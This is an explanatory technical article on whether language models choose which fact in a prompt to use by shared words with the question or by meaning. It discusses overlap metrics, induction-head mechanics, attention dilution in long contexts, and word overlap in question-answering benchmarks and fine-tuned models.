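# Shared words between question and context as a driver of which fact a language model uses

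## What it means for a model to select a fact by shared words

People often use language models to answer questions about a document that they paste into the prompt. The document usually contains many statements, but only one or a few answer the question. Fact selection is the process by which the model selects one of the document's statements as the source of its answer. A very simple explanation of this process is that the model selects the sentence that repeats the question's words.

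A model might be given the prompt "Maria repaired the bicycle. Omar sold the bike." and the question "Who repaired the bicycle?" The question shares three words with Maria's sentence ("repaired", "the", "bicycle") and one with Omar's ("the"), so a program that only counted shared words would correctly answer Maria. If the question is instead "Who fixed the bike?", the answer is still Maria, since nobody else in the text fixed anything. But the question now shares one word with her sentence ("the") and two with Omar's ("the" and "bike"), so the program would answer Omar.

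Lexical overlap is the share of the question's words that also occur in a given sentence. The overlap account is the hypothesis that a model selects the sentence with the most lexical overlap. The meaning account is the hypothesis that a model selects the sentence that answers the question (the answer sentence). Both accounts predict "Maria" for the first question. For the second, the overlap account predicts "Omar", while the meaning account still predicts "Maria".

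A correct answer to "Who repaired the bicycle?" therefore doesn't favor either account. Even a perfect score on thousands of such questions would not show which account is right. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) introduced a measure that addresses this problem for tasks in which a model compares two texts. All of its test items have high word overlap, but the overlap points to the right answer in half of them and to the wrong answer in the other half. The score is the model's performance on the first half minus its performance on the second. This gap would be very large for a model that relied only on shared words, and small or absent for one that relied on meaning.

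A gap can also have another cause. Answering "Who fixed the bike?" requires some knowledge that fixing means repairing, which the first question doesn't, and a weak model might lack that knowledge. The wrong answers help distinguish the two causes. A model that picks between the two names at random is right about half the time, whereas a model that follows overlap answers "Omar" nearly every time and scores far below chance. In a weaker and probably more realistic version of the overlap account, shared words make the model more likely to use a sentence but don't determine its choice alone.

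A model can give the same answers for two other shallow reasons. It may prefer recent sentences, in which case it answers "Omar" to both questions because his sentence is nearer the end of the prompt. Overlap and recency both predict "Omar" for "Who fixed the bike?", so an experimenter has to reverse the order of the sentences to distinguish them. The model may also prefer answers that training made likely, such as the memorized capital of a country, which *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested against a different capital stated in the prompt.

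### Measuring overlap

The basic formula divides the number of shared words by the number of words in the question. For a question Q and a sentence S:

overlap(Q, S) = |Q ∩ S| / |Q|

In *Can Question Generation Debias Question Answering Models?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2021) computed this ratio over the whole passage instead of a single sentence. They give an overlap of 4/14 for the question "Aside from recreational use, in what other arena have iPods found use?" The question has only twelve words, so they must also have counted the comma and the question mark, and the comma is apparently one of the four matches. Such conventions change the ratio, so published overlap values are not always comparable. A ratio for the whole passage may help predict how hard a question is, but only a comparison between sentences can predict which one the model will select.

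The same idea appears in the literature as ROUGE-1 precision. ROUGE is a family of scores for comparing two texts, and the "1" means that single words are compared. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025), a test of how well models find facts in long texts, uses the precision form because it measures the share of the question's tokens that occur in the context. Dividing by the length of the answer sentence instead would make a long sentence look unrelated to the question merely because it contained other material.

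Counting shared single words ignores their order. For "What chased the dog?", the sentences "The cat chased the dog" and "The dog chased the cat" both contain three of the four question words. ROUGE-2 instead counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The longest sequence shared with the question is three words in the first sentence ("chased the dog") and two in the second. A measure with no access to meaning can therefore capture some of who did what to whom, which makes the overlap account harder to refute than it first appears.

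Unweighted counts can favor irrelevant sentences because function words such as "the", "of" and "is" occur in English sentences on every subject. Suppose the question is "Who is the owner of the bicycle?" and the context contains "Maria has a bicycle" and "The roof of the shed is wet". If each distinct word counts once, the sentence about Maria shares one of the question's six words and the sentence about the roof shares three. Many researchers therefore drop function words or give them less weight. Shinoda and colleagues kept them because even these words can be important cues to the right answer. That is a good reason to count some function words, such as "before" and "after", which may determine which sentence is relevant, but it gives little support for counting "the".

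The usual remedy is to weight words by rarity. *Unsupervised Multiple Choices Question Answering* (2020) gives each word w the weight log(1 + 1/Count(w)), where Count(w) is the number of times w occurs in the passage. In the bicycle text, "the" occurs twice and gets log 1.5, about 0.41, while each of the other words gets log 2, about 0.69. *The Goldilocks Principle* (2015) also bases its weights on word frequencies in the context.

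Search engines commonly use a more elaborate score, BM25, which also adjusts for the length of a text and for repeated words. *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks* (2020) used it to compare test items with sentences from training data. Its rarity weight for a word q is

IDF(q) = log [(N − n(q) + 0.5) / (n(q) + 0.5)]

where N is the number of texts in the collection and n(q) the number that contain q. This weight needs a large collection. With the two bicycle sentences as the whole collection, "bike" gets log(1.5/1.5), which is zero, "the" gets a negative weight, and both sentences end up with the same score for either question.

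Applied to the two questions, the simpler measures give these values:

| Measure | "Who repaired the bicycle?": Maria's sentence | Omar's sentence | "Who fixed the bike?": Maria's sentence | Omar's sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words (ROUGE-1 precision) | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Shared word pairs (ROUGE-2 precision) | 2/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 1/3 |
| Longest shared sequence (ROUGE-L precision) | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/4 |
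| Sum of rarity weights | 1.79 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 1.10 |

For the second question, Omar's sentence scores highest on every measure in the table, and the rarity weights widen its lead. *Looking Under the Hood*, a study of an early question-answering system that scored sentences by the number of terms they shared with the question, explains why other weights would not change this. If the words one sentence shares with the question are a subset of those another shares, the first cannot outscore the second under any non-negative weights. Maria's sentence shares only "the", while Omar's shares "the" and "bike". The study also tried rarity weights on one of its datasets and found no improvement.

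The overlap account is precise enough to run as a program. The dataset paper *SQuAD* (2016) included a baseline that measured the overlap in single words and word pairs between the question and the sentence containing each candidate answer. It kept the candidates with the highest overlap, and a second procedure then chose among them.

Language models operate on tokens rather than words, which complicates the measurement. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and it often includes the space before a word. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Ralph", which is one token when a space precedes it but can split into "R" and "alph" when none does, as after an opening quotation mark. An exact comparison of tokens would then find no match between two uses of the same word. It can also find a match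 between unrelated words that share a fragment. Word overlap therefore only approximates what a token-matching mechanism could detect, and may be too high or too low. The paper also describes components that partly compensate for split words by using an earlier " Ralph" to predict "alph" after "R".

### Where an attention head reads and what it writes

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that each add to them. The running total at each position is called the residual stream. Within a layer, attention heads move information between positions, while the other parts work on each position separately. Attention heads must therefore be involved when a model connects a question to a sentence elsewhere in the prompt.

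A head does two things, and Elhage and colleagues showed that the mathematics keeps them apart. Write x_i for the vector at the position that receives information and x_j for the vector at the same or an earlier position. The head first computes a score for each pair:

score(i, j) = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j

It converts the scores for position i into weights A_ij that are positive and sum to one. Then it adds to position i the quantity

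output(i) = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

The matrices W_Q and W_K determine where the head reads, while W_V and W_O determine what it writes from there. For instance, after "Who repaired the bicycle?", a head at the end of the prompt might place most of its weight on the position of "Maria" and write something that makes "Maria" the most likely next token. With different W_Q and W_K, the same head could have attended to "Omar" instead, and it would then have promoted "Omar" in the same way.

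Elhage and colleagues worked this out in attention-only transformers with at most two layers. The two formulas carry over to larger models, but the vectors in them become harder to interpret. In the first layer, x_j holds little more than the identity of the token and perhaps its position. Twenty layers later, the vector at "bicycle" may also hold information about what a bicycle is and that Maria repaired it. A high score between a question and a position can therefore reflect the same token, a related meaning or something else, and the formula for the score does not distinguish these cases.

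### Matching and copying

A model answers from a text in two steps. It matches the question to a place in the context, then copies the answer from that place to the output. A single attention head may do both, or several heads in different layers may each do part of the process.

The overlap account is a claim about the matching step only. Under either account the model copies the name "Maria" from the prompt, so both need a copying mechanism. Researchers have found many attention heads that copy tokens, including induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it. These heads make the overlap account possible, but showing that it is likely would require evidence that shared tokens also determine which part of the prompt the model attends to when it answers a question.

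Two kinds of intervention can supply such evidence. The first is ablation, which disables a component, for instance by replacing its activity with its average over many other prompts. The experimenter then checks what the model can no longer do. If the model still answers "Who repaired the bicycle?" but fails on "Who fixed the bike?", the component matters for something that only the second question requires. A null result is less informative, because another component may do the same job in its place.

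Activation patching copies internal activity from one run of the model into another. One could run the bicycle text with "Who sold the bike?", save the activity at one point in the network, and insert it at the same point during a run with "Who repaired the bicycle?" If the answer changes from "Maria" to "Omar", the inserted activity affects which name the model gives. Further tests are needed to establish how, since the activity might specify which sentence to use or might already contain the name "Omar".

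Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, separated these possibilities by patching between different texts. Each prompt listed four facts in the style of "Alice eats the apple" and asked what one of the people eats. Zhou took the residual stream at the last token of one prompt, partway through the network, and put it into a run on a second prompt with other people and foods, which asked about a fact at a different position in its list. If the first prompt had asked about its second fact, for example, the test was whether the model would answer with the food in the second fact of the new list. It did so in 80.9% of cases in a Qwen model, 72.0% in a Gemma model and 51.3% in a Llama model. It gave that same food in 1.7%, 13.9% and 6.1% of cases when the patched activity came from a prompt that had asked about the same fact as the receiving run. The model rarely gave the food from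 the first text, so the activity at that point in the network specified which fact to read but did not yet contain the answer.

This is good evidence that the two steps are separate in these models, at least for short lists of similar facts. But it does not favour the meaning account, because Zhou's questions repeat the person's name from the fact they ask about. A matching step that relied on shared tokens would also have found the right fact.

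A model can also copy a word literally after finding it by a match that is not entirely literal. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) compared heads that copy from earlier text with a rule that uses only the text itself. The rule picks the earlier occurrence preceded by the longest run of tokens that matches the current ones. It chose the same place as the heads about half the time. In roughly a tenth of cases the two differed and the heads were right, and in about four fifths of those the heads' choice shared no preceding token with the current text. Their choice was usually not the latest occurrence either, which counts against a simple preference for recent text. In one case, after "said the", the heads copied "sergeant" from a passage hundreds of tokens back that read "said my convict to the sergeant". The word "the" still matched, but it must have matched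 in many places, so something other than the neighbouring words singled out this one. These cases come from continuing a story, where there is no question to supply words to match, and they include only the disagreements that the heads got right.

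## How copying after a matched token could select a sentence

Induction heads help a model predict ordinary text, which often repeats names and phrases. They could also make shared words determine a model's answer, because they select which part of the context to attend to by comparing tokens.

### The induction circuit step by step

An induction head depends on an attention head in an earlier layer. Elhage and colleagues worked out how the two operate together in small attention-only transformers. Suppose token A comes directly before token B, and A later occurs again.

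1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and stores that token's identity at the current position. The position of B now holds two facts: its own token is B, and the token before it was A.
2. In the later layer, the induction head compares the current token, the second A, with the stored token at every earlier position. The position of B gets a high score because its stored token is A.
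3. The induction head copies the token at that position, which makes B more likely to come next.

The score formula for attention heads shows why the first step is necessary. Write e(t) for the vector that a model assigns to token t before the first layer, and W_V′ and W_O′ for the matrices of the previous-token head. If that head attends only to the preceding position, the induction head's score contains the term

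score(i, j) = e(t_i)ᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_O′ W_V′ e(t_{j−1})

The term compares the current token t_i with t_{j−1}, the token before position j, while the head copies t_j. Without the earlier head, the score could only compare t_i with t_j, so a match would make the head copy the word the model had just read.

Elhage and colleagues tested the circuit on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The heads still attended to the right places, even though knowledge of English is useless on such a sequence. When the current token had not occurred earlier, they attended to the first token of the text and contributed almost nothing. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined induction heads by their behavior on repeated random tokens. They also tested whether the first step was needed by changing the architecture so that each position could mix in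 information from the one before it. Single-layer models normally never form induction heads and gain little from a longer context, but they gained much more with this change.

The circuit can produce a wrong prediction when a repeated word is followed by a different word than before. Olsson and colleagues tracked a model's predictions for the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, in which "Mrs" comes before "Dursley" twice and then before "Potter". Once induction heads had formed, the model became worse at predicting "Potter" because it predicted "Dursley" again. If the overlap account is right, a similar mistake should occur in question answering, where a shared word would lead the model to the wrong statement.

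Olsson and colleagues tested how much models rely on induction heads by ablating attention heads and measuring how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In small attention-only models, almost all of this benefit from earlier text came from induction heads. They had no ablations for their full-scale models, where the main evidence is that the heads and the benefit appear at the same point in training. The measure averages over all kinds of tokens in ordinary text, so even the result for small models is only weak evidence about how a model answers questions.

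Real induction heads are also more complicated than the three steps. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* examined a small model and found that an account close to those steps explained only 35% of the loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces. A somewhat more general account, in which the heads could also use information from several other paths through the model, explained 89%.

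### Two questions about Tim

Suppose that the context is "Tim loves tea." and that every word and punctuation mark is one token. After the previous-token head has run, the positions hold the following:

| Token | Tim | loves | tea | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored previous token | none | Tim | loves | tea |

When asked "What does Tim love?", the model starts a full-sentence answer with "Tim". The induction head then attends to "loves", where the preceding token "Tim" is stored, and promotes "loves". It also promotes "love", which follows "Tim" in the question, so other parts of the model have to favor the grammatical form, "loves". Once the model has written "loves", the head attends to "tea", where the preceding token "loves" is stored, and promotes "tea". This process produces the correct answer without requiring any representation of what "loves" means.

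A one-word answer is slightly harder to produce this way because the prompt now ends with a question mark, which doesn't occur earlier. The word before it, "love", could lead to "tea", but only if the head matches "love" to "loves", which is a different token. Another head would then have to move "tea" to the end of the prompt.

Copying the token after a match doesn't produce "Tim" in answer to "Who loves tea?", even though the question repeats two words of the sentence exactly. The token after "loves" is "tea", which is already in the question, and the token after "tea" is a full stop. A full-sentence answer doesn't help either, since "Tim" would be its first word and the head would have nothing to continue from.

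The same problem affects the question "Who repaired the bicycle?" when the context contains "Maria repaired the bicycle." The two share three consecutive words, but Maria's name comes before them and only a full stop comes after. A program that counts shared words would pick the right sentence, but simply copying what follows the matched words would not produce the answer.

The circuit can't simply run in reverse. In these models, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so the vector at "Tim", which comes before "tea", never contains anything about tea. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) discusses this pair of questions. For "What does Tim love?", a model can store "Tim" at the position of "tea" and later find "tea" by searching for "Tim". For "Who loves tea?", it can't find "Tim" by searching for "tea", because "tea" can't be stored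 at the earlier position of "Tim".

One solution is to copy the name forward while reading the sentence. An earlier head stores "Tim" at the position of "tea". When the question mentions tea, a later head matches that word to "tea" in the sentence and copies the stored name instead of the word itself. Elhage and colleagues call this V-composition, because the earlier head changes the values that the later head copies. It contributed little in the two-layer model they analyzed, but they speculated that it matters more in larger models.

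Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose a pointer instead. The model first uses "tea" to retrieve information that identifies "Tim", and a later head uses this information to attend to "Tim" and copy it. The earlier step changes the later head's query, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-composition. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also studied other lookup methods, including one that uses a clause's position in a list.

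A model could also count positions. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that some induction heads in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, work this way. An earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and retrieves its position, and the induction head then attends to the position after it. In "Tim loves tea", a head that attended two places before the matched "tea" would reach "Tim", but the same distance would fail for "Tim really loves tea". The method also needs position information in the residual stream, which rotary attention, a popular way of handling position, does not add.

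A model must do more than copy forward to answer "Who loves tea?" correctly. But all of these solutions can begin with a literal match on "tea", so the model may still have selected the sentence by the words it shares with the question.

### Choosing between several sentences

Tim's sentence was the only one that matched. If the context is "Tim loves tea. Ann loves pie." and the model has begun its answer with "Ann loves", a head that compares only the latest token gives "tea" and "pie" the same score. A head that compares the latest two tokens gives "pie" a higher score, because only the second sentence contains "Ann loves".

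Some heads compare more than one token. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) examined why models have so many seemingly redundant induction heads and found that some respond to long matching runs and others to short ones. Elhage and colleagues at first reported that the induction heads in their two-layer model drew on a single previous-token head. After correcting a software error, they found that two of the induction heads also drew on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

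Matching a run of tokens still differs from measuring lexical overlap, which counts shared words wherever they occur. The question "Who has now repaired Omar's old bicycle?" shares "repaired" and "bicycle" with Maria's sentence, but the two words are no longer in an unbroken run. To count such matches, a model could find the earlier occurrence of each question word separately and store some information about the sentence containing it at the question word's position. A later head could then combine this information at the end of the prompt. Attention heads could plausibly do this, but it would take much more than the induction circuit.

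### What forward copying predicts about word order

If a model finds answers mainly by forward copying, it should find them more easily when they come after the matched word than when they come before it. Comparing "What does Tim love?" with "Who loves tea?" would be a poor test of this, because one answer is a drink and the other is a person, and a model may be better at naming people than drinks for reasons unrelated to copying.

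A better test is to ask the same question about "Tim loves tea" and "Tea is loved by Tim", which state the same fact in opposite orders. Forward copying predicts that "Who loves tea?" is easier to answer from the second sentence and "What does Tim love?" from the first. If a model were just worse at passive sentences, it would do worse on both questions with the second sentence.

A model that stores earlier words at later positions should show the reverse pattern. In "Tim loves tea", the position of "tea" can hold Tim's name, which helps the model answer "Who loves tea?". In "Tea is loved by Tim", the name comes after "tea", so that position cannot hold it. The direction of any word-order effect therefore helps to distinguish the two mechanisms. *NoLiMa*, the long-text test by Modarressi and colleagues, contains answer sentences in both orders. An effect in either direction would not distinguish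 the overlap account from the meaning account, because reversing a sentence leaves its main words and its meaning almost unchanged.

### From the same word to a similar word

The induction head scores two tokens by comparing their vectors, so the tokens don't have to be identical to match. Training tends to give similar vectors to words that people use in similar contexts, such as "bicycle" and "bike". Suppose that all word vectors have length 1 and that the matrices between them only multiply by 12. The score is then 12 times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. An identical word scores 12, a related word with a cosine of 2/3 scores 8, and an unrelated word with a cosine of 0 scores 0. A head that learned to match identical words would therefore also match synonyms to some degree.

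In a real model, the matrices do more than multiply by a constant. They can emphasize what two synonyms have in common, so that both score 12, or emphasize spelling, so that the synonym scores close to 0. An identical word doesn't have to score highest. Olsson and colleagues gave a model with 13 billion parameters a list of labeled word pairs, where each label depended on the two words' categories, such as a month and an animal. One induction head placed about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the right category. From "January bird" it attended mainly to "April fish" and not to "grey bird", which repeats the word "bird". But the same head also copied random sequences by literal matching.

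*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) found that induction heads in the early layers of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 often match literally, while those in the middle layers match more loosely. One head responded to rhyme. From "gleam" at the end of a line, it attended to the line break after "dream" and promoted another line break as the next token. Only the matching step was looser, and the copying step was the same as in a literal induction head.

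Literal and looser matches can also contribute to the same attention score. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) splits attention scores into products of features, which are components of a vector that each represent something recognizable. In one example, the prompt mentioned "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ended in "Aunt Mary", and the model continued with "Sue". Part of the score came from matching "Mary" with the token after the earlier "Mary", as in the induction circuit. Another part came from features for the name of an aunt or uncle, which were active at both positions. These two parts were largely independent and added together. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that high attention scores arise when features at the two positions align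 within a few shared dimensions.

Kamath and colleagues also intervened on a simpler prompt, which mentioned "Aunt Sally" and later ended in "Aunt", so literal matching on "Aunt" would be enough to find "Sally". When they removed the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name at "Sally", only from the matching step of the relevant heads, the model stopped answering "Sally" and gave generic names for aunts. So even when a simple copying circuit could handle a prompt, the model may not handle it that way.

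Looser matching still does less than the meaning account requires. Luger and colleagues found heads that match antonyms, and heads that match "aunt" with "uncle". For the question "Who hates tea?", an antonym head could lead the model to "Tim loves tea". Two words can have similar vectors even when the sentence doesn't answer the question. Looser matching also makes the evidence for the two accounts harder to separate, since a model that handles synonyms may only be matching words more loosely. Concept induction heads, described in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025), are a further complication because they copy whole words by meaning.

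### An illustrative calculation

A looser match gets a lower score in the example above, but its share of the attention depends on everything else in the prompt. A head converts scores into attention weights with the softmax function:

weight of token j = exp(score_j) / Σ_k exp(score_k)

The sum in the denominator covers all the tokens to which the head can attend. The scores below are invented for illustration. Background tokens score 0, a looser match scores 8 and a literal match scores 12. The exponentials of these scores are 1, about 2,981 and about 162,755. If one of 1,000 tokens is a looser match and the rest are background, the match gets a weight of 2,981 / (2,981 + 999), or about 75%.

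| Context | Weight on the literal match | Weight on the looser match |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens, literal match only | 99% | – |
| 32,000 tokens, literal match only | 84% | – |
| 1,000 tokens, looser match only | – | 75% |
| 32,000 tokens, looser match only | – | 9% |
| 1,000 tokens, both | 98% | 2% |

In a short text without competitors, the looser match does well. A longer text harms it far more than the literal match, because thousands of background tokens together receive more attention than it does. To get half of the attention, a match needs a score of ln(T − 1), where T is the number of tokens. That is 6.9 for 1,000 tokens and 10.4 for 32,000, so a score of 8 is enough in the shorter text but not in the longer one. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) proves more generally that, in the worst case, the required lead over the other tokens grows at least in proportion to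 the logarithm of the text's length.

The last row of the table covers a distractor that repeats a question word when the answer sentence uses a synonym. For "Who fixed the bike?", the literal match would be "bike" in Omar's sentence and the looser match "bicycle" in Maria's. The literal match gets exp(12 − 8), or about 55, times as much weight as the looser one, regardless of text length. Adding one such distractor to a 1,000-token text therefore reduces the weight on the answer sentence's match more than adding 31,000 background tokens does.

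Background tokens in a real text vary in score. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) points out that a longer text also offers more chances for an irrelevant token to score highly by accident. A longer text can thus harm a match both because many weak competitors add up and because the strongest competitor scores higher.

Measurements on real models suggest that a few strong competitors can matter most. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) compared the scores of answer passages and distractors in retrieval heads, the small share of heads that carry relevant information from a long prompt to the output. It estimates that in a context of 128,000 tokens, a token in a hard distractor gets about 340 times the weight of a token in an easy one. At that ratio, hard distractors account for about 97% of the competing weight even if they make up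 only a tenth of the text. A factor of 340 corresponds to a score difference of about 5.8, so the differences of 4 and 8 in the invented example are at least plausible. But a high score alone doesn't show whether a distractor attracts attention because of repeated words or because of its subject.

A weight of 2% in one head doesn't mean that the model has a 2% chance of using the answer sentence, because the calculation covers only that head and large models have hundreds or thousands. Some of the others may score the synonym as highly as the repeated word. Heads can also compensate for one another. Kamath and colleagues had to alter roughly 3–10% of heads to change the answer in the "Aunt Sally" example, but fewer than half as many when they prevented the other heads from adjusting their attention.

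It also leaves out the other layers. An earlier layer might add information to the vector at "bicycle" that makes it a close match for "bike" when a later head compares the two. A model can also write out intermediate reasoning before it answers, which gives it more chances to find the sentence. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* argues that this helps little when the original match is weak, unless one of the intermediate tokens attends substantially to the answer sentence.

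Finally, training can make attention sharper by increasing the scores. If all the scores in the example were 1.5 times as large, the looser match's share of attention at 1,000 tokens would rise from 75% to 99% when it is the only match. With the literal distractor present, its share would fall from about 2% to 0.2%, because the gap between the two matches' scores would also grow. *The First Drop of Ink* found that slightly lowering the softmax temperature, which also sharpens attention, consistently made performance worse. Training can instead improve the matching itself. If it raised only the looser match's score, from 8 to 11, that match would get about 27% of the attention even with the literal distractor present.

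## Word overlap in question-answering data and what earlier models learned from it

Matching words can help a model only if questions tend to repeat the wording of their answer sentences. In many widely used tests they do, partly because people wrote the questions while reading the text.

### Overlap in common tests

Modarressi and colleagues measured this overlap in NoLiMa and seven other tests. Some of these are needle-in-a-haystack tests, in which a model must answer a question about a relevant sentence placed in a long irrelevant text. In the standard version, the answer sentence contains about 90% of the question's tokens.

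| Test | Text compared with the question | Shared tokens (ROUGE-1 precision) | Shared pairs (ROUGE-2 precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞Bench QA | Whole long document | 0.966 | 0.545 |
| Standard needle test | Answer sentence | 0.905 | 0.789 |
| RULER QA | Relevant document | 0.809 | 0.437 |
| HELMET (multi-document questions) | Relevant document | 0.689 | 0.304 |
| RULER, single needle | Answer sentence | 0.571 | 0.461 |
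| BABILong | Task text without background | 0.553 | 0.238 |
| NoLiMa | Answer sentence | 0.069 | 0.002 |

The rows are not directly comparable. A book-length document contains most common words somewhere, so almost any question about it will have a high ROUGE-1 score, even if no single sentence repeats much of the question. Shared token pairs are a better indication of overlap. ∞Bench has the highest single-token overlap in the table, but the standard needle test has many more shared pairs. RULER QA and HELMET have the same problem to a lesser degree, since a relevant document also contains sentences that don't answer the question.

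NoLiMa has very little overlap because its designers avoided shared keywords. For example, the question "Which character has been to Dresden?" shares only the word "to" with its answer sentence, "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House."

Overlap is hard to avoid without such a design. *KLUE* (2021), a set of Korean language tests, includes reading questions written under strict guidelines meant to reduce overlap. The questions still shared about 60% of their content with the passage, compared with 70% in the older dataset KorQuAD. A question about a person or place usually has to include the name, and the passage usually uses the same name.

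### Whether overlap singles out the answer

High overlap is useful only if the answer sentence has more of it than the other sentences do. The multiple-choice test *QuALITY* (2021) illustrates a similar point with answer options. Its articles average about 5,000 tokens, and each question has four options. Always choosing the option with the highest share of its tokens in the article gave 26.6% accuracy, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

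In other datasets, overlap is much more informative. Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, checked how often the sentence that shared the most words with a question contained the answer, ignoring function words and grammatical endings. In SQuAD it did for 76.3% of questions, although the passages had about five sentences on average. In NewsQA, where the articles had about 30 sentences, it did for 46.3%. The figure was only 4.2% for QAngaroo, whose questions require a chain of facts from several documents.

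Schlegel, Valentino and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Evaluation of Machine Reading Comprehension Gold Standards*, tested whether a very simple program could find the sentences that support an answer. They trained a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to estimate a probability, on five features of each sentence:

- the number of words it shares with the question
- the length of the longest run of words it shares with the question
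- whether it is the only sentence to contain some word from the question
- whether it is the only sentence to contain some word pair from the question
- its position in the text

They used 50 examples from each of six datasets and tested the program on examples left out of its training. Its F1 score, which combines the share of supporting sentences it found with the share of its choices that were correct, was 66% on DROP, 40% on MultiRC, 34% on ReCoRD, 26% on both HotpotQA and NewsQA, and 11% on MS MARCO. On NewsQA, it found 68% of the supporting sentences, but only 19% of the sentences it chose were correct.

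These scores show that the datasets contain usable cues, but not how much of the success came from overlap, because one of the features is position. The score for DROP may also be high partly because its questions often require arithmetic, which can mean that more sentences in a passage support the answer and that even random choices are correct more often.

The results for HotpotQA and MS MARCO are low but better than random guessing, even though both datasets include extra documents that share many words with the question. One HotpotQA question, about the "2010 population" of a city near an air force station, appears to require combining two documents, but "2010" occurs only in the sentence with the answer.

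Schlegel and colleagues also looked for small words that change a sentence's meaning in a way that matters for the question, such as "almost" in "Brady almost scored a 50 yard TD". They found only negation, in 2–4% of the examples from three datasets, so a model that ignored such words would have scored only slightly lower on these tests.

### What fine-tuned models learned

Until a few years ago, researchers usually built question-answering systems by fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on thousands of examples of one task. Sugawara and colleagues tested BiDAF, a neural model that predates this approach and learned the task from the dataset itself. On SQuAD, its F1 score, which gives partial credit for incomplete answers, was 80.6 when the sentence most similar to the question contained the answer and 66.4 when it did not. A model that always took its answer from the most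 similar sentence would have scored close to zero in the second case. Even this early model therefore does not fit the strict version of the overlap account, although the gap between its scores is compatible with the weaker version.

Shinoda and colleagues found a similar gap in their 2021 study of BERT, a Google model that many researchers fine-tuned. They compared SQuAD questions that had more than 30% of their words in common with the passage to questions that had fewer. On one set of questions, the larger BERT model gave exactly the right answer to 87.1% of the high-overlap questions and 78.7% of the low-overlap ones. On another set, the difference was only 1.4 points. Judging from the overall scores, low-overlap questions made up just 5–6% of the two sets, so a model could do well on SQuAD as a whole while doing much worse on them.

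Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, tested whether models prefer overlap when other cues work equally well. They fine-tuned BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, on questions that a model could answer with any of three cues: the answer was in the first sentence, in the sentence that shared the longest run of words with the question, and the only name or number of the right type. They then tested the models on questions for which only one cue worked. The models did best when that cue was the answer's position, in both datasets and throughout training. But they also did better with one of the other cues than with none, so they had learned a mixture of cues.

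The result was different for multiple-choice questions, where the models could use either an option's word overlap with the text and question or a word that happened to be common in correct options, such as "and". They relied more on overlap early in training and more on that word by the end. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that attention may already equip these models to detect shared words, whereas a pattern specific to one dataset takes hundreds of training steps to learn. If so, a preference for shared words could exist before any training on question answering.

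*Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* measured how reliance on word overlap depends on model size and training length, using the gap in accuracy between examples where overlap helps and examples where it misleads. For question answering, annotators rewrote 365 SQuAD questions so that nearly all their content words appeared in the text. The model had to decide whether the text answered each question, and for about half it did not. For example, a passage that mentions both a southern border and the border with Arizona does not answer "What is at the south border with Arizona?"

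The table gives the results for ELECTRA, another model of the same generation, after one and six passes through the training data.

| Model size | Accuracy where overlap helps (one pass) | Accuracy where overlap misleads (one pass) | Gap after one pass | Gap after six passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (14 million parameters) | 89.5% | 31.4% | 58.1 | 57.1 |
| Base (110 million) | 90.8% | 53.7% | 37.1 | 35.9 |
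| Large (355 million) | 89.5% | 71.4% | 18.1 | 18.8 |

When overlap was misleading, the smallest model scored well below the 50% expected from guessing, which is good evidence that overlap influenced its decisions. Almost all of the larger models' improvement came on the misleading examples. Longer training made hardly any difference.

Longer training had a much larger effect on a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For the base version of BERT, accuracy rose from 3.6% to 43.5% where overlap misled the model but fell from 97.3% to 62.0% where it helped, which narrowed the gap from 93.7 to 18.5 points. Accuracy on the ordinary test for this task changed by less than one point, so that test would not have revealed the difference.

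Longer training had mixed effects on models that learned to mark the answer in the text rather than decide whether the text contained one. ELECTRA's gap fell at every size, from 20.4 to 11.7 points for the large version, while RoBERTa's rose slightly. The study reports that some models had larger gaps halfway through the first training pass, so they may have reduced their reliance on overlap before the first measurement in the table.

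The study's question-answering results all concern whether a model accepts a question as answerable. They show that shared words can affect this judgment, but they don't show which of several sentences the model would choose as its source.

### Easier questions and competing cues

A model may do better on high-overlap questions simply because they are easier. Sugawara and colleagues found that questions their simple heuristics could not handle were more likely to require background knowledge or information from several sentences. Kwon, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do Neural Language Models Still Need Commonsense Knowledge*, similarly found that about half of the SQuAD questions that models got wrong required commonsense knowledge, compared with about a quarter of those they got right. Such questions would be harder even for a model that selected sentences purely by meaning.

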